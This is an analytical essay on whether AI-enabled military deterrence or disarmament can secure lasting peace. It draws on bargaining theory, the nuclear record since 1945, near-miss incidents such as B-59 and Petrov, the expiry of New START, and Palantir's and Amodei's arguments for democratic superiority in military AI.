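# AI-Enabled Deterrence, Disarmament and Lasting Peace

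## What deterrence and disarmament each promise

Deterrence and disarmament are two ways of keeping armed states from fighting each other. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Disarmament means deliberately reducing or abolishing a kind of weapon. Governments have pursued both since the first years of the atomic bomb, often at the same time. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the argument over how far either can be trusted.

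Military AI is more a collection of uses than a weapon in itself. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) groups these uses into intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, guidance of drones and other weapons, and cyber operations. Deterrence is AI-enabled when its threats or defences depend on AI in any of these roles. Autonomous weapons draw the most public attention. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action.

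### The two claims

Some technologists and strategists hold that AI-enabled deterrence can be enough to produce lasting peace, even while rivals stay armed and hostile. They argue that AI-based threats and defences can make an attack so hopeless, or so damaging to the attacker, that no government will choose it. Their opponents hold that lasting peace requires disarmament, because any peace that rests on threats will eventually fail.

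Peace is lasting only if a large war stays unlikely as leaders, weapons and the balance of power change. This is a much stronger condition than the absence, so far, of a war between great powers. If the chance of such a war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be about 45% (0.99^80), but for five hundred years it would be below 1%. The nuclear peace since 1945 is therefore consistent with both a sound system and one that will eventually fail. Great powers can also avoid war with each other while fighting weaker states.

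The two claims cannot both be true, at least if lasting peace counts as safety, but both can be false. Deterrence might eventually fail while some states find safety without disarming. Norway and Sweden, for example, both keep armed forces, and the peace between them does not depend on threats. Disarmament might also succeed and still leave the former rivals racing to rearm at the first quarrel.

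### When a threat deters

Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as when a state promises to answer an attack by destroying the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial relies on defences that make an attack likely to fail, such as minefields or dense air defence. Governments usually combine the two, according to the RAND Corporation's *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study of how the United States can protect distant allies. Some theorists define deterrence more broadly. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) quotes the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who also counted the promise of a reward for holding back.

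Schaub (2009) describes the underlying logic as a comparison: the adversary weighs the expected value of defiance against the expected value of compliance, and the threat works if defiance comes out lower. In the simplest case the attack is sure to succeed and holding back costs nothing. A threat then deters when

p × C > G

where G is the expected gain from the attack, C is the cost of the response, and p is the probability, as the attacker believes it, that the response will come. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 100, the believed probability must exceed 10%. Raise the cost to 1,000 and anything above 1% will do. This is why a sufficiently terrible threat can deter even when few people think anyone would carry it out.

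The threshold changes without the simplifying assumptions. If good defences leave the attacker only an even chance of success, its expected gain falls from 10 to 5, and a believed probability of punishment above 5% is enough to deter it. If it expects to lose 5 by holding back, the threshold rises to 15%. A state may expect such a loss because its position is deteriorating, or because it sees a 5% chance that it will be punished whatever it does. This is why reassurance matters. Lonergan, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, lists it among the requirements of deterrence, along with clear communication and credibility. *What Deters and Why* likewise finds that desperation and paranoia cause deterrence to fail as often as opportunism does.

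AI could change every term in the condition. It could reduce the attacker's gain by making defences harder to break, or increase it if advanced AI itself became a prize worth going to war over. It could increase the damage from retaliation by letting a state retaliate faster and against more targets, or reduce it by helping the attacker find and destroy the weapons needed to retaliate. The probability of a response might rise if a government delegated the response to a machine, because fear would not stop a machine from responding. But Lonergan points out that if nobody can call the machine off, the adversary has less reason to think that compliance will spare it.

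AI's effect on what each side believes about the other may be the hardest part to predict. Better intelligence, if the algorithms are reliable, gives each government a more accurate picture of the other's strength and intentions. But an algorithm is harder to display than a missile, and even its developers struggle to explain its outputs. Lonergan presents these as untested propositions and expects no uniform effect. That is a reasonable starting point, since AI could make each side's beliefs more or less accurate.

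### How arming for safety can backfire

The condition above takes the weapons on each side as given. In practice each side chooses them while watching the other. This produces the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when it is severe and when it is mild. One of its examples is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, but any fleet strong enough for that could also seize German trade and colonies. The British saw the German fleet as a purely offensive weapon. Jervis thinks they were half right, but they overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

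Jervis holds that much depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he splits into questions of money and timing. The first concerns arms-race stability, where neither side has a strong reason to build more or newer weapons. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, the race tends to die down. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, some analysts thought $20,000 missiles had given defence this advantage over half-million-dollar tanks, but Jervis reports that later studies left the matter open.

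A confrontation has crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first. The continental armies lacked it in July 1914 because each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, which made waiting look dangerous. The navies did not share this belief, because mines, submarines and coastal guns made an assault unpromising, and each fleet began the war by preparing to defend itself.

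Nuclear weapons changed this through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides this capability because it survives the destruction of its home port. A counterforce strike threatens it by aiming to destroy the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Jervis argues that when both sides are certain to be able to retaliate, the situation resembles one in which defence has the advantage, even though no defence against the weapons exists. Neither side gains by striking first, and a state can offset its rival's spending on a first-strike advantage by spending much less. He cautions, however, that safety now depends on what each side believes about the other's resolve, so governments may keep buying weapons to look determined.

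### Why rivals fight wars that neither can afford

The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so some settlement should always suit both better than fighting. The central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is why states sometimes fail to agree on one. Suppose one state has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would suffer losses worth a tenth of what is at stake. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50% and 70% would then leave both better off than war.

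Fearon's first explanation for war is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders badly underrated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Military AI seems prone to the same problem. If a state tried to deter a rival by revealing the software flaw that its best cyber weapon exploits, the rival could repair the flaw.

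His other main answer is the commitment problem, which arises when rivals cannot rely on each other's promises because keeping them may later stop being in the promiser's interest. This can lead to a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In an example loosely based on his model, two states dispute a stake worth 1 each year, and each year counts for 90% of the year before, so holding all of it for ever is worth 10. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 30% chance from next year on, and war does it damage worth 2. Fighting now is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state may hand over the whole stake this year, but from next year the rising state will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 3 − 2 = 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

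A permanent split of 60 to 40 in favour of the declining state would be worth 6 to it and 4 to its rival, more than either can expect from war. But the rival cannot bind itself to honour the split once it is strong, so the declining state fights rather than accept a later peace worth less to it than war. It does so even though neither state misreads the other's intentions and it does not expect an invasion. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies this reasoning to the period before one state builds an AI far beyond human ability.

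A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, hits a rival believed to be about to strike. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that striking first raises the stronger state's chance of victory from 60% to 75%, and that letting its rival strike first lowers it to 45%. With the same costs as before, the stronger state will accept no less than 65% of the stakes and its rival will concede no more than 55%, so no peaceful division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has ever caused a war by itself, since Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons until July 1914. He thinks it more likely that the advantage of striking first narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, and so makes other disputes more dangerous.

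He also considers disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but finds them less convincing as a cause of war. Powell (2006) later argued that these disputes are commitment problems too.

### What giving up a weapon involves

Disarmament differs from arms control, in which parties agree to limit their weapons but remain armed. The Washington naval agreements of the 1920s, for example, fixed the relative strength of the main fleets but abolished none of them. Disarmament also differs from obsolescence, which requires no treaty. Old fortresses lost their power to resist as firearms spread at the end of the fifteenth century. Historical cases in which a state dropped a weapon after finding a better one (disarmament by replacement) are weak evidence of its willingness to go without.

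Jervis uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to explain why disarmament is appealing but difficult. Hunters who cooperate will eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. If states are like these hunters, each one's first choice is joint disarmament, followed by being the only one armed, then an arms race, and last being the only one disarmed. Even with these preferences, each state disarms only if it expects the others to do so. If states instead prefer being the only one armed to joint disarmament, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round the rational choice is to keep their weapons.

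Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach a solution that both rank first if coordination were the only obstacle. But Jervis also worries that no government can bind its successors, a problem that talking does not remove. Breakout therefore remains possible in a disarmed world, meaning that a state could rapidly acquire a forbidden weapon it had given up or promised not to build. In his analysis, the most important factor is how badly a state would suffer if others cheated. A state can risk trusting others if it could survive the surprise and rebuild in time, but not if a hidden arsenal could destroy it in a single attack.

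Negotiators have sometimes tried to ban only the weapons that favour attack. President Roosevelt told the Geneva Disarmament Conference in 1933 that if all nations gave these up, every frontier would become secure. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga replied to this kind of proposal that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Jervis thinks Madariaga went too far, since a fixed fort cannot be used to invade anyone. Madariaga's point applies much better to AI, because a program that finds flaws in a network helps both the people who want to repair them and the people who want to break in.

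### Does powerful technology calm states or unsettle them?

Even before the atomic bomb, people hoped that a weapon might be terrible enough to end war. Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite, told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in 1892 that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He thought civilised nations would recoil and disband their armies once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. A few years later the Polish banker Jan Bloch argued that modern rifles and entrenchments had made war between great powers ruinous for everyone involved.

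The First World War confirmed much of what Bloch had said about the battlefield, but not the hope that the destructiveness of modern war would deter leaders from starting one. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, as Jervis notes, and the losses were enormous. But most decision makers in 1914 had expected a short war with small losses, like the ones Bismarck had won.

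After 1945, Kenneth Waltz and others, whom Zagare calls structural deterrence theorists, revived the hope as a theory. They explained peace by a balance of power together with the very high cost of war. Zagare, a critic of this school, argues that they added the cost of war to rescue an older theory, which held that a balance alone keeps the peace. By then, he says, evidence had accumulated that both world wars had begun between roughly equal sides.

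The opposing tradition starts from the fact that new weapons seldom reach everyone at once, so they shift power and can reward whoever moves first. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 had begun as a preventive war. Fearon's reasoning can explain this, because a state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive weapon can foresee its own decline. But he also allows that if a technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care above all about survival may become more careful.

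AI has revived both lines of thought, mostly through comparisons with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can supply concepts and warnings even where the two technologies differ, in response to the usual objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands. One difference bears directly on Nobel's hope. After Hiroshima, no government doubted how destructive a nuclear war would be, but great uncertainty remains, as Lonergan stresses, about what AI will do in a war, and an attacker cannot be deterred by harm it does not believe will happen.

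## Nuclear deterrence since 1945

The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for more than forty years without going to war, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Most arguments for AI-enabled deterrence start from this record. How far the record supports them depends on whether war between great powers has really become less likely and whether nuclear weapons are the reason.

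### Why the bomb might keep the peace

Kenneth Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) argues that leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge their chances or expect that they could live with a defeat. Neither is likely against a nuclear-armed opponent, he argued. An attacker no longer has to estimate the balance of forces, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy its main cities. Misjudging an opponent's strength, as Russian leaders misjudged Japan's in 1904, therefore matters much less. Waltz concluded that a small arsenal deters about as well as a large one, provided some of it would survive an attack, and that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful.

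Jervis argued in his later work on nuclear strategy that a government can deter a limited attack without intending to respond with a nuclear strike. He was replying to the objection that no sane government would launch such a strike, because it would invite its own destruction. Once two nuclear powers are shooting at each other, neither can be sure of keeping the fighting under control, and nuclear war would be so terrible that even a small chance of stumbling into it can deter.

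The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whose 1986 article *The Long Peace* gave the period its usual name, was more cautious about the cause. Besides nuclear weapons, he listed the presence of only two superpowers, spy satellites that made surprise attacks harder, and unwritten rules such as staying out of each other's spheres of influence. The political scientist John Mueller argued two years later that the memory of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers from fighting even without nuclear weapons.

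### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent, accepted much of this as a description of what a rational government would do. But he objected, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and a later book-length debate with Waltz, that large organisations look after the weapons, and that people in them follow routines, protect their own service and hide mistakes. He borrowed the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because small failures combine in ways nobody planned for and too fast for anyone to step in.

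In one of Sagan's cases, on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit the area around Tampa, Florida. Someone was running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators learned that the warning was false when nothing exploded. The Air Force had hurriedly turned this radar towards Cuba as a safety measure, and that measure produced the false alarm.

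Waltz answered that fear restrains everyone in the chain of command, including heads of government, and that a state confident of its second-strike capability does not need to retaliate immediately. The Moorestown alarm fits Sagan's argument because the precaution backfired, and it fits Waltz's because the Americans waited.

### Could the long peace be chance?

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether the scarcity of large wars since 1945 could be due to luck. He explains the method in a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used records of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and counted the deadliest quarter, those with 26,625 deaths or more, as large. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, an average of one every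 6.2 years. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, an average of one every 12.8 years.

He then simulated many histories of a world in which nothing changes, keeping the dates on which the 95 wars began and giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% in any century.

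By the same method, Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about a hundred years beyond 2003 before it could be distinguished from chance at the conventional 95% level. He gave a range of 100 to 140 years in an interview with Nautilus, and added that fewer might be enough with a model that included who fought whom, where and why. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) cites work by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb for the claim that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. It also quotes the Victorian historian Henry Buckle, who took almost forty years of peace before the Crimean War as a sign that war was dying out.

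In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller looked for a decline in other measures. He counted how often states used force against each other, relative to the number of pairs of states with a realistic opportunity to do so. This rate did not fall during the Cold War, when the superpowers' arsenals were largest, but it fell markedly afterwards. He did not find that wars had become less deadly once they began.

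Other researchers do find a break, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that place it around 1950 or 1965. Researchers disagree partly because they measure a war's size differently. Clauset points out that dividing deaths by world population nearly always produces a decline, whether or not war itself has changed, because population has grown so fast.

Clauset's result is weaker evidence against nuclear deterrence than it may seem. He studied wars between all states, whereas Waltz's mechanism applies most clearly to the few pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons. And if a halving in the rate of large wars would take another century to detect, his test cannot rule out that one has already happened. Clauset concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. The length of the peace is therefore weak evidence either way, and several researchers have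 compared pairs of states instead.

### Do nuclear-armed pairs fight less?

Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) compared pairs of states across the international system. It found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars become more likely when only one does. The first effect was implausibly large, as nuclear pairs appeared to be about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

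Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reran the analysis with the original data and code. In a 2013 post about the work, they traced the enormous figure to a computational error. Using the method they consider right, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight than non-nuclear pairs. They add that nuclear powers have other reasons to avoid war with each other, since conventional war between great powers is costly and most nuclear powers are far apart.

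Finding no significant difference does not show that there is no effect, especially with so few cases. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts only 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, and 25 of them had no militarised conflict. Some, such as Britain and France, were allies. The comparison group is also weak, because it gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan.

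A narrower comparison is more favourable to deterrence. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to use violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. If this is right, much of the peace depends on how people behave once a crisis has begun.

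### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near the US blockade line around Cuba. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that Moscow had sent, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. The US Navy did not know about these torpedoes, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002).

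The destroyers dropped small signalling charges to make the submarine surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the submarine captains apparently never received it. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, describe extreme heat and equipment breakdowns aboard the Soviet boats. B-59 was out of contact with Moscow, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not tell whether war had begun.

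*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes an account from aboard the submarine. According to this account, Savitsky shouted that they would blast the Americans now, and that the crew would die but sink all their ships. He then controlled his anger and consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov. He decided to surface, and the pursuing ships slowed down.

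Mozgovoi's account gives Savitsky some of the credit, while popular retellings give it all to Arkhipov and say he had a veto. The National Interest's *Exposed* adds that two officers' approval would normally have been enough to launch, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he was the brigade's chief of staff and happened to be on that boat. Arkhipov described the night at a Moscow conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive reads his talk as implicitly confirming that the captain could have used the torpedo. All this testimony dates from decades after the events, and the witnesses may remember that night as more dramatic than it was.

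Even the most cautious version supports Sagan's point that Kennedy and Khrushchev, for all their caution, could not restrain a submarine crew without radio contact. A third senior officer was on board by luck, and human judgement both created the danger and resolved it. The same day, American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to defend a spy plane that had strayed over Siberia. The Cold War International History Project (2024) credits "luck and restraint" with preventing a disaster.

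### Petrov's false alarm, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations with the United States were very bad. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more.

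Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even, but he reported it as false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and he distrusted the new satellite warning system. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, showed nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

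Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Senior commanders would have had to accept the warning, and they might well have waited for radar confirmation too, so the common claim that he single-handedly saved the world goes beyond the evidence. His judgement still mattered, because it drew on his idea of what a real attack would look like and not just on what his screen showed. A more obedient officer might have passed the alarm on as genuine. Daryl Kimball worries in his Arms Control Today editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that leaders under stress will find it harder to distrust a machine as AI enters nuclear command.

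### What near-misses say about the risk

Waltz's supporters can cite both incidents as evidence for his view. Savitsky and Petrov knew what a nuclear war would mean, and both held back under great pressure. In each case, the first mistake was not enough to cause a war. Governments also learned from the scares. For example, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline the year after the Cuban crisis.

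A record of incidents that all ended safely can rule out very unreliable safeguards, but it cannot distinguish good ones from mediocre ones. For example, if there had been twenty independent incidents, each with a 14% chance of war, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all of them ended safely (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Unreported near-misses would change this calculation.

Some researchers estimate the risk of nuclear war by breaking the path to it into steps. Martin Hellman, an engineer known for his work on cryptography, did this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in fifty years that might have set off a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that a third of such events would do so. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to nuclear use at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that nuclear use would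 lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives an annual risk between 0.02% and 0.5% by this route alone. The range is wide because the last two steps have never happened between nuclear powers, so their probabilities are guesses.

Survey estimates vary just as widely. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their average answer was 29%, or about 3.4% a year, and no attack occurred in that period. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2045. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among forecasters with strong track records. If the risk is constant, these answers equal about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. The two surveys asked about different events, so the lower figures do not show that the danger has shrunk. Even at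 these lower rates, the risk accumulates over generations, which is central to the case for abolition.

### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons might prevent nuclear war and still make smaller wars more likely. Glenn Snyder argued in the 1960s that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable the balance becomes at lower levels of violence, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that nobody will use nuclear weapons, a limited attack carries less risk. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model of the reverse case, in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the probability of conventional war.

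Kargil is the standard example. In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near the Indian town of Kargil. India fought to retake them with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but the government forbade its forces to cross the line. Under American pressure, Pakistan agreed in July to withdraw, after more than a thousand people had died.

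Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that the danger of escalation helped Pakistan, since it discouraged India from using its much larger army. This is almost the reverse of the more obvious reading, that Pakistan felt safe enough to attack because neither side would go nuclear. Robert Powell's 2015 model supports Kapur's argument. In it, a challenger that commits more force is more likely to win but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. A weak state that cares more about the dispute can exploit this, because the risk restrains its stronger rival.

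Scholars also disagree about why India held back. According to Bailo and Goldsmith, Kapur cites the Indian army chief's statement that the government wanted world opinion on its side, whereas Šumit Ganguly infers that Pakistan's arsenal was the main reason. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also credits nuclear caution. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the matter.

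They tried to avoid such disputes by estimating what would have happened without the bomb. For each of three rivalries, they built a statistical double, a weighted mix of other pairs of states whose earlier record of conflict resembled the real one. They then compared each rivalry with its double after both rivals had acquired nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought more than their double, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although the data for that pair cover only a few years. The paradox seems to hold in South Asia but not in every nuclear rivalry.

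Some violence between nuclear-armed states may have become indirect rather than ended. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) finds that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, which earlier datasets had overlooked.

In May 2025 India tested how much force nuclear deterrence allows. Gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as militant camps, some of them in the Pakistani heartland of Punjab. Air combat, drone attacks and missile strikes followed. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, Pakistan struck back at Indian ones, and the two agreed to a ceasefire the same day. Kimball's editorial asserts, without giving a source, that India attacked infrastructure related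 to nuclear weapons. The Indian air force denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site.

Deterrence may again have prevented a full-scale war between India and Pakistan, but India's attacks have escalated. India sent commandos a short way across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and hit air bases in 2025. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits nuclear deterrence with preventing a full-scale conflict since 1998, but notes that India raised the intensity over these three crises. Because each crisis ended without full-scale war, the next escalation may have looked less risky than it was.

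A state that fights this way has to do enough damage to win while staying below a threshold it cannot see. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that these two aims conflict so often that chances to coerce a nuclear rival successfully should be rare. Wars also do not reliably stay the size they start. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied annual battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008. They found that a tenfold jump from one year to the next was about as likely as a tenfold fall, and that wars between states, unlike civil wars, did not tend to de-escalate once they had become very large. The data on escalation between states come from only 18 wars, so they cannot show whether the fear of nuclear weapons limits how large such wars become.

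### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, it allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers to carry them, and required both to accept inspections. Inspections had already stopped in 2020. Without the treaty, each government depends more on its own intelligence about the other's forces, which increases the risk of the misjudgements that Waltz thought nuclear weapons had made harmless.

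Russia offered to keep the warhead limit for another year. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the United States was not interested because it did not want to restrict its own arsenal while China was expanding its arsenal. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but Kommersant says the two countries lack even a tacit understanding.

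Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the treaty expired. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to discuss ways to reduce the risk, but announced no limits. The United States wants China in any new agreement, but China refuses to accept limits until the United States and Russia have made substantial cuts. China has an estimated 600 or more warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the other two.

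## Palantir's case for deterrence built on AI

In April 2026, two months after New START expired, Palantir Technologies posted *The Technological Republic in Brief*, a 22-point political statement, on the social network X. Palantir is an American company that sells data-analysis and targeting software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the twelfth point, the company declared that the atomic age is ending and that a new era of deterrence, built on AI, is about to begin. The statement condenses a 2025 book by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his deputy Nicholas Zamiska. Karp had already made the central argument in a New York Times essay in July 2023.

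### The argument

Taken together, the three texts make roughly this case:

1. Rival states will build AI weapons whatever the United States does.
2. Software will determine who has the most powerful weapons of this century.
3. Rivals often hold back only when they face a credible threat of force.
4. The United States and its allies can therefore keep the peace by staying ahead in military AI.
5. They will stay ahead only if Silicon Valley's engineers agree to work on weapons.

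Karp (2023) responded to calls for a pause in AI development, including an open letter with more than 33,000 signatures. He accepted that the fears behind these calls had some basis, and wanted barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids or defence networks. But he thought a pause would only help adversaries, who would not stop to debate the matter. Citing Schelling's remark that the power to hurt is bargaining power, he concluded that the preconditions for a durable peace "often come only from a credible threat of war".

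In *The Technological Republic*, Karp and Zamiska (2025) want the US Department of Defense to design and buy swarms of uncrewed drones and robots, which they expect to dominate future battlefields. They argue that engineers owe their skills to the country that protects them. They also call for a new Manhattan Project so that the United States and its allies "retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated battlefield AI, in a passage quoted by Hartung (2025) in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*. Karp and Zamiska quote Alfred Nobel's belief that only terror will ever prevent nations from starting wars.

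Schelling's power to hurt belongs to deterrence by punishment. Drone swarms and targeting software mainly help an army win battles, which is closer to deterrence by denial. Karp never explains in his essay which kind he means, although the two require different weapons and can fail in different ways.

### Interests and critics

Karp told his readers that Palantir has a stake in the debate, since American and allied agencies use its software to select targets and plan missions. In 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after employees protested. Palantir took on the work, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Karp holds that Palantir's interests are fundamentally aligned with the country's. Hartung, who studies the arms industry, replies that Karp's approach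 would bring Palantir and similar firms billions of taxpayer dollars. Palantir's stake is a good reason to check its claims, though it doesn't make them false.

Much of the criticism in April 2026 concerned politics more than deterrence. DW's *Palantir* (2026) quotes Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, who called the statement "technofascism". He saw it as a plan for a world dominated by an authoritarian United States and controlled by surveillance companies. Spagnuolo (2026), in an analysis for the NATO Defense College Foundation, called the company's programme the privatisation of deterrence.

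Lonergan notes that any strategy of AI-enabled deterrence will depend on private firms, whose interests may differ from the government's. If a threat relies on software that a contractor maintains, an adversary has to judge the contractor's reliability as well as the government's resolve. Google's withdrawal from Maven shows that a contractor can pull out, and it also supports Karp's complaint about reluctant engineers.

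### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chains, developing the technology quickly, and restricting its adversaries' access to advanced chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering to share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported its aims. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's strongest adversaries would eventually find it better to accept this offer than to keep competing.

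Karp and Amodei both expect democratic states to need military superiority, and both run companies that would profit from efforts to achieve it. Karp is mostly concerned with AI for weapons and targeting, while Amodei envisions systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which would transform medicine and the economy as well as war. Karp's essay offers adversaries no inducement. Amodei's offer provides some of the reassurance that Schelling thought a threat needs, but it also creates a commitment problem, because a state asked to give up competing would have to believe that the coalition would keep sharing once nobody could force it to.

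### Does superiority deter or provoke?

Waltz explains the nuclear peace by each side's ability to restrain the other, which doesn't require either to be ahead. Under exclusive control, only one side would have that ability. The nuclear record therefore supports Palantir's case less than the company suggests when it describes one age of deterrence succeeding another.

The closest nuclear parallel is the American monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe in those years, but it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when it had no nuclear weapons. American superiority did not prevent that challenge, though it may have kept the crisis limited, since Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city.

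A state that expects to fall behind may also attack before it does. The temptation grows with the size of the coming lead, as a variation on the earlier example of a declining state shows. Two equally strong states dispute a stake worth 1 each year, or 10 in all after discounting, and war does each of them damage worth 2. Fighting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to either. Suppose one of them will have an AI lead from next year that cuts the other's chance of victory from 50% to 45%. Fighting next year would still be worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 to the weaker state. Waiting can therefore be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 to it, if its rival concedes this year's whole stake, and it has no need to attack. If the lead will instead cut its chance to 10%, fighting later would be worth 1 − 2 = −1, so it can expect no concessions then. Waiting is worth at most this year's stake of 1, and it attacks.

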